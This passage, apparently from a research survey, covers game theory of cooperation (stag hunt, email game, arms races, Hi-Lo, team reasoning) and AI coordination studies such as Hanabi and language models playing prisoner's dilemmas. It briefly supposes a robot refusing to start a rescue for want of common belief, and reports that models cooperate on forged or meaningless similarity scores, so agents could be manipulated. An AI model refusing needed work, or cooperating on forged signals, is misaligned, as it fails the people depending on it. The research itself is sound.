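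Whether Ann and Ben can cooperate also depends on how the messages work. If Ann's computer sends one message and Ben's can't reply, she can be 90 per cent sure that he received it, and both can hunt stag even at λ = 0. Adding confirmations makes things worse because Ann notices when one is missing and can't ignore it. *Coordination in an email game without “almost common knowledge”* reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which a mediator informs both players in the same way. If messages fail rarely enough, the players can choose the risky action without many levels of knowledge about each other. However, *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and for larger groups who meet publicly but never all at once. The problem therefore extends beyond two people whose computers automatically confirm messages, though a sensible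 choice of protocol can sometimes avoid it.

### How much doubt cooperation can survive

Common belief requires certainty at every level, which is more than the hunters need. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). Something is common *p*-belief in a group if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on without end. They showed, roughly, that if the players' payoffs are very likely to be common *p*-belief for some *p* close to 1, any equilibrium of the game without doubts about payoffs has a close counterpart in the game with those doubts.

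In the electronic mail game, Ann's willingness is common *p*-belief only for values of *p* up to 0.47, no matter how many messages get through. That limit is below the break-even probability for selfish hunters (λ = 0) and above it for hunters with a common objective (λ = 1), which is why the same messages are enough for cooperation in the second case but not the first.

Ben's initial doubt about Ann was large, at 50 per cent. In *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (1997), Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris studied the effects of very small doubts. They called an equilibrium robust if every game that differs from the original only by sufficiently small doubts about payoffs has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour. They allowed the players' private information to be arbitrarily complicated, so a robust equilibrium has to survive the worst possible pattern of who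 knows what.

In the stag hunt, the worst pattern is a chain of cases that the hunters can't tell apart. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that Ben is committed to hare, and Ann can't tell this case from another in which he is an ordinary hunter. At λ = 0 she hunts stag only if the second case makes up at least 75 per cent of the two, so she hunts hare even if the second is almost three times as likely as the first. Ann may therefore hunt hare in up to 3 per cent of cases although Ben is willing to hunt stag. Ben may be unable to tell these from another 9 per cent, in which he then hunts hare, and Ann may be unable to tell those from another 27 per cent. One more step covers the remaining cases, so a 1 per cent chance that Ben is committed to hare is enough to stop both hunters from ever hunting stag.

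At λ = 1 Ann hunts stag if the harmless case makes up at least 37.5 per cent of the combined probability of the two cases. She hunts hare only if the harmless case is less than 0.6 times as likely as the hostile one (0.375/0.625). Each link in the chain is therefore less than 0.6 times as likely as the one before, and the whole chain, including the original 1 per cent, adds up to at most 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 per cent. Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium of a two-player game like this one is robust if the players' break-even probabilities for it add up to less than 1. Hunting stag together meets this condition when λ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, hunting hare together is the robust equilibrium.

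Takashi Ui extended the good news in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (2001). In a common-payoff game with any number of players and actions, the best outcome survives small doubts, provided that no other outcome is equally good. The doubts he considered are of the kind Ben has about Ann, in which each player is very likely to have the normal payoffs but might be committed to some action. (His theorem covers a wider class of games, in which a single function tracks every player's gain or loss from changing its own action.)

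The stag hunt at λ = 1 shows why. Let δ be the chance that at least one hunter is committed to hare. Suppose the ordinary hunters follow the plan with the highest average total payoff, where a plan specifies what each of them does for every possible observation. This plan is an equilibrium because any change that helped one hunter would raise the total for both, which the plan already maximizes.

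Always hunting stag gives a total of 8 when both are ordinary hunters and at least 3 otherwise, so it averages at least 8 − 5δ. A plan under which they miss the stag with probability *m* gives at most 8(1 − *m*) + 6*m*, or 8 − 2*m*, because the next-best total is 6. The best plan can't do worse than always hunting stag, so

8 − 2*m* ≥ 8 − 5δ, which gives *m* ≤ 2.5δ.

If the chance of a committed hunter is 1 per cent, the hunters can catch the stag at least 97.5 per cent of the time, however confusing their private information is.

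This substantially supports the view that shared objectives are enough, because agents who share an objective don't have to be certain that they do, and they can tolerate some uncertainty about each other's beliefs. But the theorem only establishes that a good equilibrium exists, and the equilibrium in which everyone hunts hare remains. The bound also assumes that the hunters start from the same prior, as Dai's two AIs do. If Ann and Ben start from different priors, doubts can spread much further.

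### Arms races between states that prefer peace

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) returns to Schelling's question with two countries that are unsure about each other's payoffs. They decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Other country arms | Other country doesn't arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | −*c* | μ − *c* |
| Doesn't arm | −*d* | 0 |

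Here *c* is what arming costs the country, μ is the small advantage of being the only one armed, and *d* is the harm of being the only one unarmed, which is larger than any possible value of *c*. A country with a cost above μ likes mutual peace best but would rather arm than be the only one unarmed. A country with a cost below μ arms no matter what it expects the other to do. Each country knows its own cost but not the other's.

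Suppose *d* is 10, μ is 0.08 and the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1 per cent of possible countries then have a cost below 0.08 and always arm. A country that expects the other to arm with probability *p* does best to arm when its own cost is below 0.08(1 − *p*) + 10*p*.

With *p* at 0.01, this threshold is about 0.18, so the 2.2 per cent of countries with costs below that will arm. That raises *p* to 0.022, which raises the threshold, so 3.8 per cent will arm. Repeating the step brings the share to 5.7 per cent. After eleven steps more than half of countries will arm, and after fourteen all of them will. The only equilibrium is an arms race, even though 99 per cent of countries would prefer that neither side arm, and the remaining 1 per cent would still prefer that to both sides arming.

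Baliga and Sjöström proved that this happens whenever the share of countries with costs below *c*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c* for every possible value of *c*. They called this the multiplier condition. It fails if low costs are rare enough. For example, suppose the share with costs below *c* is (*c*/8)², and μ is 0.8 so that 1 per cent of countries still always arm. The process then stops almost at once, in an equilibrium where about 1.3 per cent of countries arm.

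The players in Schelling's simple model avoided this spiral because each knew exactly how likely the other was to attack without good reason, and the players who would not do so were all alike. When costs vary continuously, some country always only just feels safe and arms as soon as the risk rises slightly. These countries spiral even though they understand their situation perfectly, whereas Jervis had thought that spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. The spiral does require each country to be unsure of the other's cost, and it would not take hold if everyone knew one country's cost.

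The countries in the model care only about themselves. Suppose instead that all but the hostile 1 per cent gave the other country's payoff the same weight as their own. Arming against an unarmed neighbour would then count as a serious loss, because of the harm *d* to the neighbour. Such a country would arm only if *c* were below (2*p* − 1)(*d* − μ), which requires it to think the other is more likely than not to arm. A 1 per cent risk therefore wouldn't start a spiral. The model is a good argument that well-meaning but self-interested agents need to trust each other, but a much weaker one for agents who fully share an objective.

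Talk can also help, even though every country has a motive to sound peaceful whatever it plans to do, as in Aumann's game. If aggressive countries said "Hawk" and peaceful ones said "Dove", an aggressive country would do better by saying "Dove" too. Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which the message is still informative, because only countries between the most aggressive and the most peaceful say "Hawk". With the numbers above, their equations give the following.

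| Cost of arming | Share of countries | Message | What the country does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.12 | 14% | Dove | Arms |
| 1.12 to 1.58 | 6% | Hawk | Arms unless the other also said Hawk |
| Above 1.58 | 80% | Dove | Arms only if the other said Hawk |

Countries with the lowest costs of arming plan to arm in any case, so they say "Dove", the message most likely to keep the other side unarmed. Countries with high costs also say "Dove", because "Hawk" would usually get them into an arms race. A country with intermediate costs is most afraid of guessing wrong about what the other side will do, so it says "Hawk". This provokes most other countries into arming, but the country then knows what they will do and can match it. Two countries that both say "Hawk" can safely stay unarmed, because a country that always arms would have said "Dove".

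In this example, talk raises the chance of neither country arming from zero to about 65 per cent. If only one country in 10,000 always armed, the figure would be about 95 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as such countries become rarer. But in 22 per cent of cases in the original example, one country arms against a neighbour that trusted it. Baliga and Sjöström showed that some of these betrayals are unavoidable, since any equilibrium that sometimes keeps the peace must let the most aggressive countries hide their intentions. They compared these countries to Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without meaning to keep it.

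In another equilibrium, the countries use the same two messages but keep the peace only about half the time, and in yet another they ignore what they hear and always arm. Talk makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and countries that want more assurance may have to use signals that require some sacrifice to send.

### Acting together without common belief

The hunters and the countries all choose at the same time. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argued in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* that agents who act at different times can work together without ever having common belief. Earlier researchers had assumed they couldn't, reasoning that nobody does their part of a joint task without expecting everyone else to do theirs.

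In one of their examples, a general finds an enemy camp that she is too weak to attack. She has to move on, but she knows that a second general will pass the next day. Following her training, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to explain them. The next morning she hears, falsely, that the second general has been captured, and she gives up on the plan. He arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the retreating enemy runs into the traps. The generals win the battle together, but they never both believe in the plan at the same time, because she gives up on it before he hears of it.

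The generals did have the right beliefs when they acted. When she set the traps, she expected him to attack, and when he attacked, he believed that she had set them and had expected him to come. Friedenberg and Halpern called this action-stamped common belief. It means that whenever an agent acts towards the plan, it believes that everyone will do their part, that everyone else believes this whenever they act, and so on.

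The difference could matter for machines. In another example, rescuers enter a collapsed building and prop up the roof so that a robot can take it apart from outside. They expect the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. By then the rescuers may have given up hope, so the robot can't be sure they still believe in the plan. A robot programmed to require common belief would refuse to start, and everyone would have to wait a week for heavier equipment, even though the rescuers have already done their part and it no longer matters what they think.

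Friedenberg and Halpern also proved that action-stamped common belief is both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, if joint behaviour means that nobody acts without believing that everyone will do their part. The result is less surprising than it sounds, because in their model this rule holds in every situation that an agent considers possible. An agent who acts therefore assumes that the others follow the rule, that they assume the same about everyone else, and so on. The two researchers acknowledged that the conclusion may strike some readers as obvious. Belief in their model also has no degrees, whereas a hunter can act on a probability of 0.75 or less.

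The argument doesn't help selfish hunters in the electronic mail game, because agents who must act simultaneously still need ordinary common belief to meet this standard. It does help agents who take turns or work in stages, as people and machines often do.

It also weakens the claim that agents must believe their objectives are shared. The theorem is about whether agents expect each other to act, and places no conditions on what they think the others want. Friedenberg and Halpern endorsed the philosopher Olle Blomberg's argument that people can act together even if one of them wrongly thinks the others have a different purpose. Ann might believe that Ben doesn't care about venison and hunts only because someone pays him. If she is confident that he will stay at his post anyway, she has enough reason to stay at hers.

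## The case that agents with a known common objective still need a joint plan

Even if Ann and Ben have common belief that they want the same thing, they still have to choose actions that fit together. The usual illustration is Hi-Lo, a game that goes back to Schelling and was named by the economist Michael Bacharach. Two players each choose High or Low without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently.

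Hi-Lo is a common-payoff game because the players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Making them care about each other multiplies every payoff by 1 + λ, which doesn't change which outcomes they prefer. If they know all this about each other and still have trouble coordinating, the cause can't be conflicting aims or mistrust.

### Why High is hard to justify

If Ben chooses High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* to Ann and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better for her if *p* is above 1/3. Ann should choose High if she has reason to expect that Ben will, but his choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her, so this reasoning gives neither of them a starting point. If each expected the other to choose Low, each would do best by choosing Low. In *Team Reasoning*, Karpus and Gold also mention a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability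 1/3. The players then get 2/3 on average, which is less than the 1 they would each get if both chose Low.

*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) examines several ways to justify choosing High. With no idea what Ben will do, Ann might treat his two choices as equally likely. Her expected payoff is then 1 from High and 0.5 from Low, so she chooses High. But if this reasoning is good, Ben will reason the same way and be certain to choose High, which contradicts Ann's assumption that his choices are equally likely.

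High also stands out as the better option, but Ann still needs a reason to think Ben will act on what stands out. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten simply added a principle that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They regarded this as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up because of Aumann's argument about worthless promises.

In experiments almost everyone chooses High, so Hi-Lo is mostly a problem for the theory. One possible explanation is that players expect their partner to pick at random, or think their partner expects them to do so. In either case they succeed because somebody has a false belief, and it would be strange if sensible people needed a mistake to get 2 instead of 1.

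### Asking what we should do

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people sometimes use team reasoning. Ann asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect Ben to do?" She looks for the combination of choices that is best for the two of them and then does her part in it.

Gold and Sugden set out the argument explicitly in *Theories of Team Agency* (2007). Roughly, Ann and Ben each think of themselves as members of a group that acts as one agent. Each wants the group to do as well as possible, and it does best only if both choose High. If all of this is common knowledge between them, Ann should choose High. She doesn't have to predict Ben's choice first, which would depend on his prediction of hers. By the same argument, hunters who share an objective should hunt stag.

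Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about how much assurance Ann needs. In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier payoffs, the players get a total of 4 if only one cooperates and 2 if neither does. So Bacharach's theory allows a team reasoner who cares about this total to cooperate even if she is sure her partner will defect. Sugden thought people reason as a team only when they have grounds to believe the others will too. In his version, Ann needs to know how Ben reasons as well as what he wants.

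Critics can object that team reasoning assumes what it was supposed to explain, namely why Ann should expect Ben to do his part. Assuming that they both think as a team comes very close to assuming that he will. Neither of the theory's founders, Bacharach and Sugden, claimed that rationality requires people to think this way. Bacharach saw it as a psychological matter. Sugden saw it as a choice that cannot be judged by how well it serves a person's goals, because someone must first settle whose goals count.

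Gold and Colman favour the theory but concede much of this. They doubt that anyone can show that team reasoning is the best way to pursue one's goals, and think a moral argument for it is more likely to succeed.

The objection is a good one against team reasoning as a proof that High is rational, but it is weaker against team reasoning as a rule for designed agents. A developer who builds both players can have them follow the rule. If different developers build them, each has to guess what the other did, and the original difficulty returns.

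### How one cautious member can hold back a group

Larger groups find it harder to coordinate, even when everyone agrees on the best outcome. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives the example of a faculty meeting that can't start until everyone is there. All the members would like it to start on time, but none wants to wait, so each tries to arrive at the same time as the last person.

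The best-known experiments on this problem come from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In dollars, a student's payoff for the round was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The students played repeatedly and learned the group's lowest effort after each round. Later, most of them played a version in which effort was free, then the original game again, and some finally played it in pairs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives these figures:

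| Version, in the order played | Chose 7 in first round | Chose 1 in first round | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large groups | 31% | 2% | 72% chose 1 by round 10 |
| Large groups, effort free | 84% | 5% | 96% chose 7 by round 5 |
| Large groups, effort costly again | 25% | 37% | 84% chose 1 by round 5 |
| Pairs, same partner | 42% | 26% | 90% chose 7 by round 7 |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 37% | 23% | No clear trend |

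The students clearly understood the game, since they chose 7 when it cost them nothing. But their success ended when the cost returned. Most pairs that stayed together reached the best outcome, even though they had recently seen coordination collapse twice in a large group.

Simple arithmetic shows why group size could make such a difference. Suppose Ann thinks that every other student will choose either 7 or 1. If she chooses 7, she gets $1.30 if all the others do too and $0.10 otherwise. If she chooses 1, she gets $0.70 for certain. So she should choose 7 only if there is at least an even chance that all the others will. In a pair, she has to be at least 50 per cent sure of the other student. In a group of 15 whose members decide independently, she has to be about 95 per cent sure of each of the other 14, because 0.95 to the power of 14 is roughly a half.

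These students all preferred the same outcome, but they didn't strictly share an objective, since each paid for her own effort and kept her own earnings. If Ann counted everyone's dollars equally, she would be much more willing to take the risk. Choosing 7 when someone else chooses 1 would still waste $0.60, but if all the others choose 7 and Ann chooses 1, the group's total falls from $19.50 to $2.10. She should then choose 7 if there is at least a 1 in 30 chance that all the others will, which requires her to be about 78 per cent sure of each of them. In a pair, she would need to be only 25 per cent sure of the other person. The problem is therefore probably less severe for agents who share an objective than it was in the experiments, although such agents still need more confidence in each member as the group grows.

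Fear of a cautious member may also explain less of the first round than this arithmetic suggests. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Iriberri (2008), in *Comparing Models of Strategic Thinking*, found that the students' first choices looked more like those of people who treat the rest of the group as a single person than those of people who consider each member separately. Someone who thinks like this needs only an even chance that the others will choose 7, however many there are. That would help explain why the large groups started out fairly hopeful.

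The decline came afterwards, and Crawford explains it convincingly. Suppose 14 members are above the group's lowest effort, and each has a 5 per cent chance of going below it in the next round because she is slightly more pessimistic than the rest. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 51 per cent, and the others follow her down. When the large groups first played, their lowest effort fell in 9 of the 13 rounds in which it still could. It hardly ever recovers, because everyone at the bottom has to move up at the same time. In the large groups with costly effort, it rose only once in 102 rounds. In a pair, the person with the lower effort knows that she may be the one holding the pair back, so she has a reason to raise hers.

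Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Many researchers reproduced the collapse with large groups, but groups did better when the best outcome paid more, effort cost less, or they had more rounds to experiment. Devetag and Ortmann concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. This fits the evidence from stag hunts, where two-way announcements helped pairs a great deal.

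### Partners who trained separately

Agents who use team reasoning do their part in the best combination of actions, but sometimes several combinations are equally good. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, as long as everyone in the country does the same.

When two drivers meet at a crossroads, one should go and the other should stop. Crawford points out that they can't do this reliably unless something distinguishes their positions. Two copies of one program that see the same situation and always respond to it in the same way will both go or both stop. If they choose at random, they succeed at most half the time. A traffic light solves the problem by showing them different colours. Copies may therefore need some difference between them to achieve an objective they share completely.

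AI agents that learn together usually arrive at a joint plan by trial and error, but that plan can fail with a new partner. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. They can give a limited number of hints about the colours or numbers in another player's hand, and together they try to play the cards of each colour in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Agents that train with each other for millions of games often invent conventions that a new partner wouldn't know, such as using a hint about red to mean "play your newest card".

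*“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), by Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer, Alex Peysakhovich and Jakob Foerster, reports that agents trained with one of the best methods of the time scored about 24 with their training partners. When paired with agents from separate runs of the same method, they averaged below 3. All the agents were trained to get a high score, but those from different runs had learned different codes.

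Other-Play prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so the method shuffles them during training, and one agent's red may be the other's blue. A convention that gives red a special meaning then stops working, so the agents learn conventions that treat all colours alike.

Hu and colleagues explained the idea with a simpler game. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine, but with a partner from another training run they match only one time in nine and average about 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play can't tell the nine apart, so they choose the tenth and get 0.9. The best plan for strangers therefore differs from the best plan for partners who can agree beforehand, and a team reasoner has to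 take this into account.

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average score with separately trained partners to about 15, or 22 when the agents also learned to predict their own cards. By 2021, agents trained with off-belief learning scored almost as well in the two-player game with separately trained partners as with the partners they trained with. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a move without assuming that it follows a private convention.

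Researchers have since studied more varied partners. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), Arjun Sudhakar and colleagues trained an agent on text descriptions of the game. It can play in games of two to five players and cooperate with agents trained by other methods, even though those agents cooperate poorly with each other. Unfamiliar partners are therefore less of an obstacle than they were in 2020, at least in a game with fixed rules and a single agreed score.

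### Success without understanding

Agents can also coordinate perfectly while misreading each other. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), simple learning agents in separate rooms invent a code. In each round, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the other, which can't see the light and has to open or close a switch. They take turns in the two roles. Both receive the same reward, but neither knows in advance which action goes with which colour or sees what happens in the other room.

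In 1,000 runs with two agents, the pairs ended up earning essentially the full reward. But in about half the cases, the receiver responded to a signal differently from how the sender would have.

Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. When Ann sees red she sends A, and Ben opens the switch. When Ben sees green he also sends A, and Ann closes it. Both are rewarded each time, so neither has any reason to change. But A means red when Ann sends it and green when Ben does. If each assumes that the other uses A the same way, both will wrongly conclude that red requires a closed switch.

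When Cara joins, she hears A from Ann for red and from Ben for green, so no single response to A is right for both. After another 10,000 rounds, the groups of three averaged 0.80 out of 1. The pairs that had shared a code from the start adapted to the newcomer, while those with opposite codes mostly didn't.

Three agents that all dealt with one another from the start almost always developed a shared code, and a fourth could join them successfully. Cara prevents the misunderstanding because Ann and Ben both have to send signals that she can read in one way. When Kondylidis and colleagues kept two of the three agents apart during training, the opposite readings returned. These agents are very simple, and real ones could often ask each other what they mean, but a long record of success with one partner is still weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

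### Whether better communication will be enough

Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Since agents with the same objective can believe each other's announcements, one of them can say what it will do and the others can follow. This would solve Hi-Lo and settle which lever to pull. Greater ability is less likely to end conflicts between agents with different aims, because it can also help each side pursue its own interests.

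But agents may have to act within a fraction of a second, keep information private, or work in settings too complicated to discuss in full. They also have to notice that there is something to agree on. And they must use the same words for the same actions, which they may not do if they have different tools. More messages would not have helped Ann and Ben discover that A meant different things to them, because every message seemed to work.

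Hammond and colleagues tested a case in which the agents had no chance to agree on a convention. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which in their setup meant moving left. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The test used versions of GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. Newer models might well notice the mismatch, but they would still need enough time to agree on a side before the ambulance arrived.

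## The case that similar reasoning and enforceable rules matter more than similar objectives

Most drivers on a road are going to different places and don't know each other's plans. They avoid crashes largely because they react to traffic in similar ways and can lose their licences for breaking the rules. Some researchers think cooperation in general depends less on whether agents have similar objectives than on whether they reason similarly and face enforceable rules.

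The prisoner's dilemma is a hard test of this view, because its players care only about their own payoffs.

### Playing against a copy

Suppose Ann and Ben are copies of the same computer program and play the prisoner's dilemma once. As before, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each cares only about its own payoff and knows the other is a copy.

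By the usual argument, Ann should defect whatever she expects Ben to do. But two copies facing the same problem will make the same choice. Ann will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so it also seems that she should cooperate.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would cause. This favours defecting, because Ann's choice has no effect on Ben's. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its action is evidence of. This favours cooperating, because Ann's cooperating would be excellent evidence that Ben is cooperating too.

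The usual objection to evidential reasoning is that it treats a sign as a cause. Suppose a gene causes both heart attacks and late rising. Sleeping in is then a sign of higher risk, but getting up earlier doesn't reduce that risk. Defenders can reply that Ann and Ben, as copies, are more closely linked than this, because both choices come from the same calculation and Ann can't reach an answer that Ben doesn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also cites the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who constructed cases in which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time.

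Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, which long had little practical importance because people rarely meet anyone who decides exactly as they do. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, point out that AI agents will often meet such partners, because many agents run on the same few large language models (LLMs).

Copies decide alike, but in this game their objectives are only parallel, like those of Francis and Charles. Copies can even have completely opposed interests. Two copies of a chess program choose their moves in the same way, but one wins only if the other loses. Their similarity gives them no reason to cooperate, because no outcome is better for both than another. For Ann to have a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, she and Ben must reason and choose alike (decision similarity), and there must be an outcome that both prefer to mutual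 defection.

The Hanabi agents from separate training runs were in the reverse position, with a shared objective but different ways of choosing.

### When the partner is only similar

Suppose now that Ben makes the same choice as Ann with probability *b* and otherwise defects. If Ann reasons evidentially, she expects 3*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so she should cooperate if *b* is above 1/3. The caring weight λ has the same threshold in this game. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 3, so it is worthwhile if she values his payoff more than a third as much as her own, or if she has more than a one-in-three chance of receiving the same 3 from him.

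The result depends on what Ben does when he doesn't match Ann. If he does the opposite of whatever she does, cooperating yields 3*b* and defecting yields 4 − 3*b*, so she should cooperate only if *b* exceeds 2/3. If someone tells Ann that Ben is "60 per cent similar" to her, she should defect on this reading and cooperate on the other.

Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept on the first reading. Suppose all players follow the same strategy and one considers switching to another. In a Nash equilibrium, she assumes that the others would stay put. In a *b*-similarity equilibrium, she assumes that each of them would switch with her with probability *b*, and even so she can't gain by switching. At *b* = 0 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. At *b* = 1, the players must be doing whatever is best for them when they all choose alike. (Between these extremes, some games have no such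 equilibrium.)

Kundu and colleagues also proved a lower limit on players' payoffs in these equilibria. With two players, each gets at least the best payoff available from making the same choice, minus *R*(1 − *b*), where *R* is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs a player can get.

In the stag hunt with selfish hunters (λ = 0), the best payoff from choosing alike is 4 and *R* is also 4, so each hunter must get at least

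4 − 4(1 − *b*) = 4*b*.

If *b* is above 3/4, this is more than the 3 that a hunter gets from hare, so hunting hare together is no longer an equilibrium. A hunter considering a switch to stag now expects her partner to switch too, often enough to justify the risk. A shared objective could not do this, since even at λ = 1 neither hunter had a reason to switch alone. The common payoff in Hi-Lo also gave neither player a reason to leave Low alone, but if *b* is above 1/2, Low is no longer stable, because switching to High would be worth 2*b* to each player, more than the 1 they get at Low.

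This is an advantage over shared objectives, but only for problems that agents can solve by choosing alike. Two copies of the same agent at a crossroads, for example, still both go or both stop. The guarantee also weakens quickly as groups grow, because it depends on everyone switching together. In a group of 15 with *b* at 0.9, the chance that all 14 others would switch with Ann is about 23 per cent.

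### Acting on a measured difference

A causal reasoner would reject this calculation because Ann's switching doesn't cause Ben to switch. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) presents a way for similar agents to cooperate that a causal reasoner can accept.

In the model, two owners, Ann and Ben, each hand the decision to a program. Before acting, each program receives a number that measures how different the two programs are, with some random noise added. It cooperates if the number is no higher than a threshold chosen by its owner. Earlier researchers had studied programs that could read each other's entire code, which reveals much more than a single number. Owners would seldom permit such access, and reading the code is impractical for large neural networks.

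One of their examples uses the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma above. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus noise drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the measured difference never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate and each owner gets 3. The table shows what happens if Ben keeps his threshold at 1 and Ann lowers hers.

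| Ann's threshold | Ann's program cooperates | Ben's program cooperates | Ann's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

For example, if Ann lowers her threshold to 0.75, the gap becomes 0.25. Her program then cooperates only if the noise is below 0.5, and Ben's only if it is below 0.75. Ann saves 1 whenever her program defects, or 0.5 on average, but she loses 3 whenever Ben's program defects, or 0.75 on average. Raising her threshold above 1 would also widen the gap and would save her nothing. Neither owner can gain by changing their threshold while the other's stays the same, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Ann doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence of anything, because changing her program directly changes the number that Ben's program receives.

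Other equilibria remain. If both owners choose 0.5, their programs each cooperate half the time, and if both choose 0, their programs never cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in games like this one, given a reasonable measure of difference, the best equilibrium is unique and pays both players equally, so they have no reason to disagree about which good outcome to aim for. But agents may not find it on their own. In experiments on a more complicated version, randomly initialized neural networks that learned by adapting to each other generally ended up defecting. Networks that had first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents reached partial cooperation.

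### How language models respond to similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues tested whether language models would cooperate based on a stated similarity score. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got nothing. The researchers told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage from 0 to 100, and that the other agent saw this score too. They also told it that each agent was trying to maximise its own points, so nothing in the instructions suggested a shared objective. They sampled each decision ten times.

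| Model | Response as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores of about 60 to 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then fell back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated slightly more as it rose |

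Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Each score is only a rough estimate from ten samples, but the difference between 0 and 100 per cent is too large to be due to chance.

The six models that switched seem to have been calculating their own payoffs rather than acting out of kinship. With these payoffs, the theoretical threshold for *b* is 1/2. When Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10, the threshold fell to 0.2 and 0.1, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10 to 30 per cent. The models' written reasoning constantly mentioned their own payoffs and hardly ever mentioned the players' total. GPT 5.4 mini drew the opposite conclusion from the same information. When told that its partner was 100 per cent similar, it reasoned that both would see that defecting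 was dominant, and so both would defect.

Other results give less reason to rely on similarity. In a three-player game, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42 per cent of the time, even at high similarity scores. Gemma cooperated much less when the researchers described the same score as a percentage of difference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

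The source of the score also mattered surprisingly little. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised this, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. People make similar mistakes. For example, they tend to be more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. If an AI agent makes this mistake, anyone able to forge a score could get it to cooperate and then exploit it.

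Models also usually judged another model highly similar to themselves after reading its answers and explanations on a set of test questions, even on difficult academic questions where their answers often differed. On those questions, models almost always defected when similarity scores were based on matching answers. When the scores came from their own judgements, they achieved about 62 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating. The models weren't necessarily wrong to cooperate, since two agents may disagree about mathematics and still approach a prisoner's dilemma in the same way. But nobody has shown that the models' judgements measure this kind of similarity.

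### Inferring similarity from behaviour

An agent could also work out for itself which other agents it resembles. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ideal agent that considers many hypotheses about the world, each covering the agent's own behaviour as well as everyone else's. The agent treats its own choices as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

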